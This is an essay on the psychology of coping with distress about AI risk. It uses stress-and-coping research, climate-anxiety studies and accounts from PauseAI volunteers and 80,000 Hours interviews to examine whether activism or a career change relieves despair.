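# Activism and career change as ways of coping with distress about AI risk

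## The claim that taking action relieves despair about AI

Some people who believe that artificial intelligence may cause a catastrophe respond by protesting, volunteering for a campaign, or leaving their job for one in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing disaster. They do this to reduce the danger, but campaigners, and occasionally career advisers, also tell them that taking action will make them feel better. This is a claim about psychology, and whether it is true does not depend on whether the protest or new job makes anyone safer.

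They fear an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the most familiar version, companies build systems more capable than people, the systems pursue aims their makers never intended, and nobody can stop them. In *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, Qureshi (2026) interviewed a cofounder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who puts this loss of control first but adds engineered pandemics and the concentration of power among very few people.

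AI risk distress is the fear, grief, hopelessness or preoccupation caused by beliefs about AI risk, and it varies a good deal from person to person. Hutchinson (2026), in *Feelings about the end of the world*, collected the reactions of friends and acquaintances. One had a couple of months of low mood when AI progressed faster than they expected. Another compares it to crossing a very high glass bridge. Mostly he looks ahead and everything is normal, but when he looks down, vertigo overwhelms him. Someone else can no longer picture the future and so struggles to make ordinary decisions about it. Hutchinson's own fear centers on a son who might not reach adulthood.

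Distress about AI is not in itself a mental disorder. Clinicians diagnose generalised anxiety disorder when someone worries excessively about many things, on most days for at least six months, finds the worry hard to control, and suffers or functions worse because of it. A person can dread AI and still sleep, work and enjoy meals. Someone can also have both, and the disorder would be just as worth treating if their fears about AI were correct.

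Treatment may need adjusting for people who fear existential risks, though. A common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy has the patient weigh the evidence for and against a worry. In the 80,000 Hours transcript *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, calls this exercise unhelpful for these people. He says they have usually weighed the evidence already and concluded that the danger is real.

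Nobody seems to have surveyed the general population for distress about AI risk. Research suggests that extinction is not most people's main worry about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns. A 2025 University of Zurich study also found people more afraid for their jobs than for humanity's survival. But these rankings do not measure how badly the fear affects those who have it. Distress is not rare among people who work on such dangers. In a survey by Greenberg's team, described in the 80,000 Hours interview, 29% reported depression or hopelessness and 22% reported a fear of death, either their own or other people's. Only 60 to 110 people answered each question, and some of them worked on factory farming rather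 than AI.

### The advice to new volunteers

The pause movement, made up of groups that campaign to halt or slow the development of the most powerful AI systems, makes the claim most plainly. One of them, PauseAI US, has founded more than 50 volunteer-led local groups across 25 states. In an online discussion that began with someone describing nightmares about dying within five years because of AI, a longtime PauseAI US volunteer shared the advice they give every newcomer: "Action is the antidote to anxiety." The volunteer wrote that anxiety tends to fall once a person acts on its cause, "because you are happening to it rather than the reverse."

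The rest of the volunteer's advice qualifies the slogan considerably. The volunteer tells newcomers that ordinary mental health tools still work on this fear, and that they should listen to professionals and to the people who love them. Anyone in an acute crisis, or whose activism has become unsustainable, should put getting well before everything else. The volunteer adds that not everyone will respond in the same way.

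The volunteer's story begins in March 2023. Their fear of extinction grew over about a year, even though they were giving money to AI risk organisations, helping with projects that bring people into AI safety, and doing a lot of online work for PauseAI. They knew that all of this stayed within their comfort zone. One evening they broke down sobbing in the shower, feeling that the world really was going to end and that they were not doing enough to stop it. They then decided to do whatever seemed most useful, even if they did not want to do it.

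The volunteer, alone in Arizona, founded a local group called PauseAI Phoenix. The volunteer started with flyers, reasoning that even a person with social anxiety could hardly go wrong handing someone a piece of paper. The volunteer expected mockery and humiliation, but almost everyone was nice, and it was even fun. Later the volunteer met with a state representative, a state senator and a member of Congress, and by the volunteer's account all three grew more concerned. The state representative drafted an AI transparency bill after a single meeting and introduced it. The member of Congress, who had earlier talked of having to beat China, said he was interested in supporting a global AI treaty. The group now holds small, regular events. It lists seven attendees for one meeting and lobbying workshop, and 17 for a webinar.

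The volunteer now feels "anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't." The anxiety is now about talking to people and preparing presentations, rather than about the end of the world. The volunteer still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon.

This account is good evidence that one person's dread of extinction gave way to something closer to stage fright, and that inactivity now brings that person low. It doesn't show that action is an antidote to despair, and it includes some evidence against that slogan, since the fear rose throughout a year of donating and volunteering online. If action helped, it was face-to-face action, taken after the volunteer resolved to stop holding back. Handing out flyers also looks a lot like exposure treatment for social anxiety, in which a patient does the feared thing and finds that the expected humiliation does not come. That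 would explain a smaller fear of strangers, but not obviously a smaller fear of AI. The volunteer also mentions having done "a lot of processing", and some of the change may be due to the passage of time.

PauseAI's *Take action* emphasizes impact rather than comfort, assuring newcomers that their actions matter more than they think. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* moves directly from hopelessness to an invitation to join.

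### What field-building organisations promise

Field-building consists of the courses, fellowships, student groups and career advice meant to bring more people into work on AI safety. The organisations that do it generally do not offer relief from despair as a reason to join.

Of three prominent sources, 80,000 Hours comes closest to claiming that action relieves despair. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd makes a "selfish case" for helping and says he feels "a bit less stressed" when doing his part. This is a modest claim about his own experience. He also describes gratitude, even amazement, at being able to play any part in one of the most important things ever to happen, which is closer to offering meaning than relief.

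The 80,000 Hours interview with Greenberg goes further, though most of it concerns the psychological cost of such work. Rodriguez tells Greenberg that some people in the survey found their anxiety went down once they started working on the problem, and that doing even something small was easier to bear than passive dread. A couple of them objected that the question about how hard the work had been on their mental health had no option for saying it had helped. Because the questionnaire was built around difficulties, improvement could appear only in stray comments, so the survey cannot show how many people felt better. Neither speaker offers a career change as a treatment, and elsewhere, in *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good*, 80,000 Hours refers its audience to summaries of treatments for anxiety and depression.

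BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses on AI safety, presents itself as a route to impact rather than a remedy for fear. It says in *About this blog* that its mission is to "build the workforce that protects humanity", and it describes its courses as designed for driven people determined to make a real difference.

AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site for newcomers, comes closest to rejecting the idea that action relieves despair. Its answer to *How can I update my emotional state* discusses emotions in terms of how they affect work on the problem, and doesn't offer that work as a source of relief. It recommends a balance between feeling motivated and not feeling overwhelmed. People who are entirely unmoved by the prospect of catastrophe, it says, may pay lip service to the problem without trying to solve it, while panic leads to rushed, unthinking action. For readers who want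 to feel the danger more, it suggests imagining the deaths of particular friends and relatives.

The slogan reflects the view of a volunteer in the pause movement more than the message of the institutions that recruit for AI safety careers. Those institutions mostly offer people the chance to be useful.

### Taking the claim apart

"Action relieves despair" bundles together several statements, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

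The claim may mean that people who act feel less dread when they think about AI. Dread is separate from a person's estimate of the risk, and the Phoenix volunteer lost much of the dread while remaining very pessimistic. But mofeien, an online commenter who had been badly frightened about three years earlier, had felt better after managing to disconnect emotionally. When mofeien decided to do something about AI after all, the anxiety and grimness came back, more concretely than before. Meeting other campaigners at a PauseAI conference and talking with friends then helped keep despair away.

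The kind of activity probably matters. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg describes a friend who flies regularly but remains terrified of it because he constantly checks the weather reports and cancels if they look doubtful. He learns that flying is safe for people who check. Greenberg thinks compulsive news-reading keeps fear alive in the same way, and a campaigner who follows every new AI model to stay informed could easily fall into this habit.

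General mood is a separate measure from fear about AI. Someone might stop dreading extinction but become equally worried about work, which would improve their score on a questionnaire about AI fears but not on one about mood. Daily functioning (sleep, work, looking after other people, making ordinary decisions) doesn't necessarily follow mood either. Campaigning could improve a person's mood while leaving them little time for rest or friends, or it could add structure to their week while they still felt wretched.

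The idea that hopelessness gives way to purpose has the best related clinical evidence. Behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression, is based on the observation that depressed people stop doing things they find pleasant or worthwhile, which deepens their depression. The patient lists such activities, predicts how enjoyable each will be, does it, and rates it afterwards. The rating is usually higher than the prediction. Greenberg thinks this fits the advice to find a problem and work on it. It may, but the activities can be anything the patient used to value, such as a walk or supper with friends. The treatment's success is not evidence that activism in particular is needed, let alone activism about the thing that frightens the patient.

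Any benefit may be temporary. Drawing on conversations with therapists whose patients work on existential risks, Rodriguez tells Greenberg that some people feel an initial high, followed by a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, with burnout among those who stay longer. A study of volunteers in their first month and one of volunteers in their third year could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

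The hardest thing to establish is that the action itself brings the benefit, rather than some trait of the people who act. People who found local groups may start out with more energy or more friends than people who stay at home, and might have recovered sooner in any case. They may also act when they feel worst, as the Phoenix volunteer did, and people at their lowest point often feel better later whatever they do. The longtime volunteers who recommend activism aren't a fair sample either, because people it made more miserable may well have left before they could warn anybody. A proper test would randomly assign some of a group of distressed people to take part in a campaign, and follow everyone for a year or more. Failing that, researchers would need at least to measure the same people before and after they acted, and compare them with similar people who did nothing.

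Even if the claim passed all these tests, it wouldn't show that the action did any good in the world. Todd's relief comes from feeling that he has worked out what he can do and is doing it, but a person can feel that way and be wrong. An organiser at PauseAI US has complained that people drawn to the group often grow frustrated with protests, which need a lot of cooperation and start small, and prefer to dream of going viral with a post or video. They can make a post or video alone within days, but the organiser thinks it will probably achieve very little. Making it may well be more soothing than protesting. A meeting with a legislator could be useful even if the volunteer is nervous and feels dreadful throughout.

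Psychologists define coping as whatever a person thinks and does to manage a demand that strains or exceeds their resources. Problem-focused coping means trying to change the situation that causes the distress, as the Phoenix volunteer did by lobbying. Emotion-focused coping means trying to change the feeling directly, for example through distraction, comfort-seeking or avoidance, and mofeien's emotional disconnection was of this kind. Meaning-focused coping means drawing on values, purpose, trust or revised goals to sustain oneself while the threat remains. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of resources last updated in 2023, describes an ideal of wellbeing that would hold even if the chance of solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, dropped to zero. Activism can be any of the three kinds of coping. A protest may shift a policy,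 distract someone for an afternoon, or let them act on their values, and only the first hope requires them to have some influence over what happens with AI.

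## Problem-focused coping and the limits of one person's control

The distinction between changing a situation and changing a feeling comes from the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, who set out their model of coping in the 1984 book *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping*. In *Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter*, Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues (1986) tested the model by interviewing 75 married couples five times each about the most stressful event of the past week.

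In the model, a person first judges whether anything they care about is at stake, a step called primary appraisal. A parent who reads that AI could kill everyone might conclude that their child's life is at stake. In secondary appraisal, the parent asks what they can do. Folkman and colleagues had people rate four possibilities: that they could change the situation, had to accept it, needed to know more before they could act, and had to hold themselves back from doing what they wanted. Together, the two appraisals determine whether the person sees the situation as a threat or as a challenge they might master.

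After trying to cope, a person reappraises the situation in light of the result. For example, a parent who writes to a legislator about AI may conclude from a form letter that nothing they do matters, or from an invitation to a meeting that they can make a difference. That conclusion changes what they try next.

The model depends on perceived control, which is how much a person believes their actions can affect an outcome, and that belief can be wrong. Folkman and colleagues also let people judge for themselves how an encounter had turned out. Someone can be satisfied even though the problem remains, if they feel they handled it as well as anyone could expect. The model therefore allows for a person to feel better about AI even when AI is no safer.

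### What counts as working on the problem

Folkman and colleagues classify coping as problem-focused or emotion-focused by its purpose, regardless of whether it works. Lobbying for a bill to pause AI development is problem-focused even if the bill fails. Someone who attends the same lobbying meeting only to stop thinking about AI for an afternoon is doing emotion-focused coping. Most people do both at once. In an earlier study by Folkman and Lazarus, middle-aged adults used both kinds in over 98% of the stressful episodes they reported.

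Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Regulating Stress* breaks problem-focused coping into the steps of everyday problem-solving: identifying the problem, considering possible solutions, weighing their pros and cons, and picking one. Compulsive news checking can look like the start of this process, because an hour of reading about the latest AI model feels like research. Research is sometimes necessary. When the people Folkman and colleagues interviewed felt they needed to know more before they could act, they made more plans and turned to other people more.

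The words "before they could act" suggest a test, which is whether anything the reader might find would change what they do next. A volunteer who reads an AI bill the night before meeting its sponsor easily passes, but someone who refreshes a feed at 2 a.m. when no decision depends on it does not. Nobody seems to have studied checking AI news in these terms, so the test is based on the definition rather than on evidence about who feels better.

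### The goodness-of-fit hypothesis

Folkman, Lazarus and a colleague proposed in 1979 that coping works best when it fits the situation, an idea called the goodness-of-fit hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people should do better by trying to change stressors they can control and by managing their feelings about those they can't, because trying to change an uncontrollable stressor may make them feel worse.

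Most people have very little control over whether AI causes a catastrophe. If the hypothesis is right and applies here, advising a frightened person to work on the problem could deepen their distress, which is the opposite of what the pause movement promises in its slogan.

Forsythe and Compas (1987), in *Interaction of Cognitive Appraisals of Stressful Events and Coping*, asked 84 college students to pick the most distressing major event of the past six months. Many chose a relative's illness or death, or the move to college. The students said whether they had a great deal of control over the event or very little, filled in a checklist of coping strategies, and rated their psychological symptoms over the previous week. The average symptom scores, where higher is worse, followed the predicted pattern:

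| Control over the event | Leaned toward problem-focused coping | Leaned toward emotion-focused coping |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 97.1 | 106.0 |
| Very little | 110.6 | 93.0 |

Among students who felt they had little control over an event, those who leaned toward problem-solving scored almost 18 points worse. Forsythe and Compas suggest that failed attempts to change the event may remind people how little control they have. An AI campaigner could feel the same way when a company releases a more powerful model the week after a protest.

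But this pattern appeared only in the balance between the two kinds of coping. When Forsythe and Compas looked at each kind separately, control made no difference, and students who did more of either had more symptoms. The pattern also disappeared for daily hassles such as a bad exam. Because the students answered everything in one sitting, nobody can tell whether futile problem-solving made them feel bad or feeling bad led them to attempt it. Applying the result to AI is also difficult because students mostly reported control over events they thought they had caused, so they may have been rating control over the cause rather than over what happened next.

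*Adjustment to a Low-Control Situation* (Terry and Hynes, 1998) gives stronger evidence because it followed women over time through a failed attempt at in vitro fertilisation. Terry and Hynes measured the women's distress before the attempt, within two weeks of their learning that it had failed, when 171 women took part, and six weeks after that. Most had said beforehand that they had no control at all over the outcome. Women who tried harder to manage the problem, for instance by finding out more about their infertility, were more distressed in the first weeks after the failure, even after Terry and Hynes allowed for earlier distress. Their partners, asked separately, reported a similar pattern. The link was mainly confined to those first weeks.

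But a failed round of treatment is over, whereas the catastrophe that AI campaigners fear hasn't happened. Campaigning may therefore have more in common with planning another round than with struggling against a known result. The questionnaire also asked about plans for further treatment, but Terry and Hynes left those answers out of the analysis because they had only two questions on the subject.

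Other tests give weaker or conflicting results on whether problem-focused coping hurts when control is low. Terry and Hynes describe earlier research by Vitaliano and colleagues, which found no significant link between problem-focused coping and depression in three groups of people facing events they saw as unchangeable. Park, Folkman and Bostrom (2001), in *Appraisals of controllability and coping in caregivers and HIV+ men*, followed 305 gay men for two years, most of them under the strain of caring for someone, and found support for the hypothesis, mainly for problem-focused coping. Each man's mood varied with how well his coping fitted his situation at the time, but men whose coping fitted better in general were no less depressed than the others.

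Leslie-Miller, Joormann and Quinn (2024), in *Coping Flexibility*, had 75 students describe the most stressful event of each day for a week. The pattern they predicted for problem-focused coping was not statistically significant (p = .080). A longer diary study of 190 undergraduates found that problem-solving was more strongly linked to good mood when the students had more control. This implies that problem-solving has a smaller benefit when control is low, but not that it does harm. In wartime research cited in *The Coping Circumplex Model*, planning and active coping were unrelated to anxiety during the war, but people who used them after it were less distressed.

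Whether emotion-focused coping helps depends largely on the form it takes. Leslie-Miller and colleagues found that on very stressful days when students felt they had little control, those who used more emotion-focused coping than usual felt less depressed. Acceptance and looking for something positive in the situation seemed to account for most of this. Terry and Hynes likewise found less distress among women who tried to accept what had happened or see it more objectively. Women who daydreamed of a better time or hoped for a miracle were more distressed, both soon after the news and six weeks later. So a person who can't control AI has some reason to practise acceptance, but the hypothesis doesn't justify pretending the danger doesn't exist.

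Reviews of the field don't settle whether matching one's coping to the situation helps. In *Coping Flexibility and Psychological Adjustment to Stressful Life Changes*, Cheng, Lau and Chan (2014) pooled research from 1978 to 2013 and found a small to moderate average correlation (.23) between flexible coping and good adjustment. But researchers have defined flexibility in five different ways, and only one of them is matching one's coping to the situation. A review of 15 studies of people with chronic illnesses found that control affected the usefulness of some coping strategies but not others. Most of those studies surveyed people only once.

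Few of these stressors closely resemble AI risk. *Adrenal cortical response to stress at Three Mile Island* examines a more similar one, living near a damaged nuclear power plant, a danger that no resident could fix alone. The residents had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol than people living elsewhere, and their coping style was not significantly related to those levels.

There is fairly good evidence that acceptance and reframing help when control is low, but only patchy evidence that problem-focused coping does harm. Applying either result to AI activism is an inference, since nobody in these studies was trying to prevent a shared future catastrophe that each person could influence only very slightly.

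### One volunteer in ten thousand

Nobody knows how slight that influence is, but some invented figures make the difficulty clear. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Ten thousand volunteers, all equally useful, campaign together and cut the chance to 9%. They have removed one percentage point of risk, and each volunteer's average share is a ten-thousandth of it:

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

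With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by one in a million saves an expected 8,000 lives. That figure is a probability multiplied by a number of people, so a volunteer could never point to 8,000 survivors. By that measure, volunteering is an extremely good use of a weekend.

One volunteer's work on AI risk does almost nothing for their own safety. If 10,000 volunteers together lower the chance of dying from AI from 10% to 9%, each one's equal share lowers the danger to them and their children from 10% to 9.9999%. Even with everyone's work counted, each volunteer still faces a 9% chance of dying, which is most of the danger that frightened them.

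In real campaigns, some people affect the outcome more than others. If a bill passes by one vote, a few people's efforts may have been decisive while everyone else's made no difference. The ten-thousandth volunteer may add much less than the tenth. But it's hard to think of a realistic way to divide the credit that would give an ordinary volunteer much control over their own survival.

So if volunteering relieves fear, the volunteer's greater safety is a poor explanation. Volunteers might overestimate their influence, in which case the relief could vanish after a defeat. They might care about those 8,000 expected lives and take satisfaction in having done their share. They might take comfort in collective efficacy, the belief that their group can achieve its aim, since the 10,000 volunteers together did something none of them could do alone. Or they might find meaning in the effort, a form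 of coping that Maria Ojala has studied among young people worried about climate change.

Activists may also gain control over something more immediate. A volunteer who can't decide whether a company trains a dangerous AI system can still make sure a stall opens on time with enough flyers, or arrange, prepare for and attend a meeting with a legislator. These goals are finite, and volunteers can usually tell whether they have met them.

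Folkman and colleagues describe how a stressful episode can end while the larger problem continues. One man was waiting for the results of his wife's laboratory tests. The episode ended when he heard the results, although doctors had found no treatment for her symptoms. A campaigner's week may contain several episodes that end this way, because a campaigner can finish a presentation without being able to end the risk of extinction. This would fit the story of the PauseAI Phoenix volunteer, who began to worry about presentations and conversations instead of the end of the world.

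It's less clear that control over an immediate goal reduces the larger fear. In one experiment, people with more control over an anagram task solved more anagrams and reported less anxiety. But the task they controlled was also the source of their stress. A volunteer who runs a stall has control over the stall but not over AI, so they may dread AI just as much afterward.

Goodness of fit suggests that how volunteers feel could depend heavily on how they judge their own work. They can largely control whether a meeting goes well, but the same meeting might leave them feeling worse if they judge it by whether AI companies have slowed down, which they mostly can't control. No one appears to have tested this, but researchers could do so by having activists rate their control over each outcome separately and tracking their mood for several months.

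### Choosing actions that feel like progress

If near goals bring relief, people who act to feel better may choose their goals badly. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, describes feeling pulled to grasp at one research agenda, plan or technique after another in the hope that something in it would ease the fear. The commenter worries that in the rush "to do anything" about a terrifying and confusing threat, people have ended up with "many plans in need of purpose."

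The argument's premise is that people who act for relief will keep doing whatever relieves them and drop whatever doesn't. This is plausible, but few people act only for relief. The Phoenix volunteer, for example, took on tasks they didn't want to do because those tasks seemed the most useful.

The next premise is that relief comes from a sense of progress, which people get most easily from quick, visible results. Handing out a box of flyers by noon can provide it, while three months of reading draft legislation may not. Folkman and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that action for its own sake reliably makes people feel better. One item on their checklist described trying something the person didn't expect to work, just to be doing something. They grouped it with standing one's ground and expressing anger under the name confrontive coping. People did somewhat more of this in encounters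 that ended unsatisfactorily (an average score of 3.98, against 3.31 in satisfactory ones), though the difference was not statistically significant. Deliberate planning was clearly more common in encounters that ended well (7.59 against 6.33). However, the study covered personal troubles rather than political campaigns, and the item about doing something was only a minor part of its group.

The argument's most convincing premise is that a sense of progress on AI risk is a poor guide to actual progress. Someone who patches a roof finds out whether the patch works when it next rains, but nobody can compare repeated extinctions to learn which precautions help. The LessWrong commenter thinks people don't know what a solution would look like, or which apparent steps toward one are real, but this goes too far for some kinds of work. Anyone can check whether a legislature passed an AI transparency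 law, even if they can't check how much safer the law made them.

If these premises hold, people looking for relief will drift toward work that comforts them, whether or not it reduces the danger. The commenter thinks whole groups can do the same, because a movement can't go on indefinitely without some sign of success and will start counting whatever is easy to see as success. Urgency, which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US discusses in an essay, leaves people less time to notice the drift.

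Some of that work could do harm. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that people who go to work in AI hoping to help usually end up making AI systems more capable, which he thinks makes the situation worse. He gives no figures for how often this happens, but handing out flyers carries far less of this risk. He also tells readers to consider that they may be fooling themselves.

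A defender of action can reply that an imperfect choice may still help. If one volunteer in the invented campaign picked tasks so much for comfort that they achieved only a tenth of the average, their share would still be worth 800 expected lives. A critic who thinks the volunteer chose wrongly would need to show that they would otherwise have done something better, and for many frightened people the realistic alternative is spending the evening following bad news. The LessWrong commenter asks people to look clearly at the problem and accept when they are confused, but does not recommend doing nothing. Mowshowitz supports fighting for a good outcome even when success is unlikely, as long as people also live a normal life and remember how easily they can fail to help.

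This reply works against the charge that comforting actions are inefficient, but not when the action makes catastrophe more likely. Finding a harmful job soothing doesn't make it less harmful, and may lead the person to stay in it longer. How carefully people need to check their motives therefore depends on what they are about to do. Someone deciding whether to spend Saturday at a stall can reasonably try it and see how they feel. Someone deciding whether to join an AI company needs to ask, before feeling any relief, whether the job would reduce the danger, preferably with help from someone with no stake in the answer.

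## Meaning-focused coping and how it compares with action

Lazarus and Folkman's model sorted coping into two kinds, changing the problem and changing the feelings it causes. Folkman added a third, meaning-focused coping, in the 1990s because of a study of men who could do almost nothing about their problem. The men felt very low, but they also felt good surprisingly often.

In April 1990 her team at the University of California, San Francisco began recruiting gay and bisexual men whose partners had AIDS, lived at home and needed help with everyday tasks. Doctors had no treatment that could stop the disease. The men gave injections, managed intravenous lines and dealt with insurers, knowing that their partners would probably die soon. A second group of men had HIV but had healthy partners. Interviewers saw each man every two months for two years, then twice a year for three more.

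At first the interviewers asked only about the most stressful event of the past week. Several men objected that this missed an important part of how they coped. About a year into the study, the team began ending each interview by asking the man to describe something from that week that made him feel good, meant something to him and helped him get through a day.

*Positive Meaningful Events and Coping in the Context of HIV/AIDS* (Folkman, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1997) analysed 215 such events described by 36 men, 24 of them caregivers. When the men joined the study, their average score for depressed mood was 18.11, about twice the general population's average of 9 and above the cutoff of 16 for risk of major depression. Yet they reported positive moods about as often as the national norm and could reach satisfying states of mind about as easily as university students.

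This was puzzling because researchers had mostly judged coping by how much it reduced distress, a practice that Folkman and Moskowitz criticise in *Positive affect and the other side of coping* (2000). By that standard these men were coping badly, yet they still had good moods. They had neither solved the problem nor calmed down, so something else must have been sustaining those moods.

Most of the good events were ordinary. Social occasions made up 35%, followed by entertainment, conversations and work. One man was at a wedding where his partner's ex-wife made the photographer wait until he had joined the family picture. Another man got full marks on the first quiz of a tax course. The most common reasons these events mattered were feeling connected to other people (22%) and getting a break (21%). A sense of control accounted for only 4%. People frightened by AI are in a different position,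 but these results give some reason to doubt that they must feel in control of AI before they can feel better.

The sample may make the men look a little more resilient than they were, because Folkman and colleagues included only those who had already described at least five good events. But *Stress and Coping in Gay Male Caregivers of Men with AIDS*, a later summary of the whole project by Folkman, Chesney and colleagues, reports that with very few exceptions the men could name a good event at every interview. It is harder to tell whether these events helped the men cope, because recalling a pleasant phone call when an interviewer asks for one doesn't show that the call helped.

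The team's results on positive reappraisal, or finding something good in a bad situation, are more useful here. Among 110 men in the project, those who did more of it had more positive moods both while caring for their partners and after their partners died. The 1997 chapter reports that reappraisal reduced negative mood only during bereavement, while the later summary reports that it did so during both periods. In either case, the link with positive mood is more dependable. Someone who takes up meaning-focused coping to stop dreading AI may therefore be disappointed, even if it makes their life better.

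### What counts as meaning-focused coping

*Blessings or burdens*, a study of Asian family caregivers, lists five forms of meaning-focused coping that Folkman and Moskowitz identified: discovering benefits in caregiving, reminding oneself of them, setting goals that give a sense of competence, reordering priorities as things change, and finding positive meaning in ordinary events.

Most of these are easy to imagine in someone worried about AI. A campaigner might replace the goal of stopping dangerous AI with that of getting three legislators to read a bill. A volunteer might see a benefit in the friends they have made through the work, without thinking the danger itself is good. Someone who believes that people should warn their neighbours of a danger can live up to that value by warning them, however the neighbours respond. Ordinary events, such as supper with those neighbours, may also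 come to matter more.

Maria Ojala, a psychologist at the University of Oulu in Finland, adds trust in other people and what she calls defiant hope. Her lecture *How do young people cope with climate change?* (Ojala, 2025) illustrates both with remarks from young Swedes. One child trusts scientists because they are working really hard on a solution. An older student thinks if no one felt hope, everyone might as well give up.

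Denial differs from all of this because it changes the person's belief about the danger. A father who decides that AI can't be dangerous, because he couldn't bear it if it were, feels better only as long as he doesn't look closely. If he turns to wishful thinking, he still believes in the danger but thinks a rescue is likely because he wants one. If he resigns himself, he sees the danger clearly but gives up the goal of preventing it and doesn't replace it with another. The men in San Francisco who coped through avoidance, by escaping into fantasy or distraction, keeping the situation at a distance or blaming themselves, had more depressed moods and took bereavement harder.

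Trust is the hardest form to classify. "The safety researchers will work it out" could be a fair judgement by someone who has looked at their work, or it could be wishful thinking. The difference is whether evidence, such as a serious failure, would make the person trust the researchers less. If nothing would, their trust is probably closer to denial.

### Ojala's studies of young people and climate change

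Nobody seems to have measured meaning-focused coping in people distressed about AI. The closest substitute is Ojala's research on climate change, which no individual can stop either, but applying that research to AI is an inference. Climate change is slower and far more familiar, and everyone can do something small about it at home.

In one study, Ojala asked 348 Swedes, from 11-year-olds to university students, how they coped with worry about the climate and how they kept up hope. According to the systematic review *Positive Youth Development in the Context of Climate Change*, they found hope mainly through meaning-focused coping, but usually managed worry by distancing themselves from the problem or trying to solve it. This resembles the San Francisco result, in that meaning added good feelings more than it removed bad ones. Another review, *Understanding the Spectrum of Anxiety Responses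 to Climate Change*, praises the study's size but says that Ojala described the sampling poorly and did not validate the findings.

She then turned the answers into a questionnaire and gave it to 293 Swedish 12-year-olds (Ojala, 2012, *How do children cope with global climate change?*). For problem-focused coping, they rated how true it was that they thought about what they could do, searched for information about it, and talked with family and friends about what would help. The meaning-focused statements were about hope, faith in humanity, growing public concern, and trust in scientists, politicians and environmental organisations. A third group of statements played down the danger, for instance that it was exaggerated or that warmer summers were something to look forward to.

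The table gives the correlations, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| | Problem-focused | Meaning-focused | Playing the danger down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative mood in the past week | .19 | −.12 | −.16 |
| Life satisfaction | no clear link | .22 | no clear link |
| Optimism about the climate | .18 | .61 | no clear link |
| Belief that they could help, alone or together | .51 | .43 | −.39 |
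| Environmentally friendly behaviour | .70 | .29 | −.38 |

Children who did more problem-focused coping were in somewhat worse moods. They also worried more about the climate (a correlation of .48), and once Ojala controlled for that worry, the link between coping and bad moods nearly disappeared. Perhaps looking for solutions made them worry. Ojala admits it is equally possible that anxious children worry about everything, including the climate, and look for solutions because of that worry.

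Among children who did little meaning-focused coping, those who did more problem-focused coping had clearly worse moods, with a regression slope of .44. Among children who did a lot of meaning-focused coping, the slope was only .10, too small to distinguish from zero. Optimism about the climate made a similar difference. Children varied widely around these averages, though. Problem-focused coping, meaning-focused coping and their interaction together explained only 11% of the variation in negative mood.

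Oddly, Ojala also found that among children who did little problem-focused coping, those with a stronger sense of purpose in life were in worse moods than those with a weaker one. If the effect is real, people who care about the world but do nothing for it may tend to be unhappy, which would support the advice of the volunteers who urge frightened people to act. But the effect was small, and Ojala thinks it may be a fluke.

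The questionnaire has two weaknesses that matter when it is applied to worry about AI. First, its problem-focused items cover thinking, searching and talking, so a child could score high without taking any action. Someone worried about AI might likewise score high by reading about what could be done, without going to a campaign meeting. Second, its meaning-focused items are nearly all about hope and trust. A campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone, but keeps going because it is right to resist, would score low on them despite relying heavily on meaning.

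In *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents*, Ojala (2013) repeated the survey with 321 older teenagers and found similar results. Problem-focused coping was again associated with bad moods, and worry again explained the link, while meaning-focused coping was associated with wellbeing and optimism. But in her 2025 lecture she cites only the study of 12-year-olds for the claim that meaning-focused coping protects young people who do a lot of problem-focused coping. She also cites a 2023 study with Marlis Wullenkord in which meaning-focused coping weakened the link between worry and pessimism.

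Salla Veijonaho's doctoral thesis, which followed Finnish adolescents for up to three years, provides better evidence on action. The University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents* summarises the results. When adolescents did more for the environment than they usually did, they later became more distressed about the climate. When they were more distressed than usual, they did less a year later. But adolescents with hope and trust in society did more when their distress rose, and doing more did not make them more anxious.

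Because Veijonaho compared each adolescent with their own usual level, an anxious temperament can't easily explain these results. Something else that changed during the same year, such as a new friend or a frightening film, still could. Veijonaho's explanation is that acting can show young people how big the problem is, and that some take too much personal responsibility for it. The same could happen to someone who starts volunteering on AI risk, since they may learn several new alarming arguments within a month.

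A newer study doesn't support a simple ranking with meaning-focused coping at the top. Martin, Treble and colleagues (2025), including Ojala, surveyed a non-random sample of about 800 Canadian adolescents for *Psychometric properties of an Adapted Climate Change Coping Scale*. Every kind of coping they measured, including problem-focused coping, distraction and playing the danger down, was associated with better wellbeing, while the links with mental health problems were mixed. *Meaning making and fostering radical hope*, a 2024 review of research on eco-anxiety in young people, also notes that nobody has yet validated Ojala's model across varied groups of children.

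In studies of young people and climate change, problem-focused coping without hope or trust has been associated with more distress in Sweden and Finland, though not clearly in Canada. Meaning-focused coping differs from denial mainly in that people who use it keep acting. In the 2012 study, children who played down the danger were also in slightly better moods.

### One act, two kinds of coping

Suppose two people hand out the same leaflets about AI at the same station. One wants commuters to write to their legislators, and the other thinks that a decent person who knows of a danger warns people about it. Judged by purpose, the first is doing problem-focused coping and the second meaning-focused coping, though an observer couldn't tell them apart. If a study showed that leaflets at stations never lead anyone to write to a legislator, the first ought to try something else, while the second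 might carry on.

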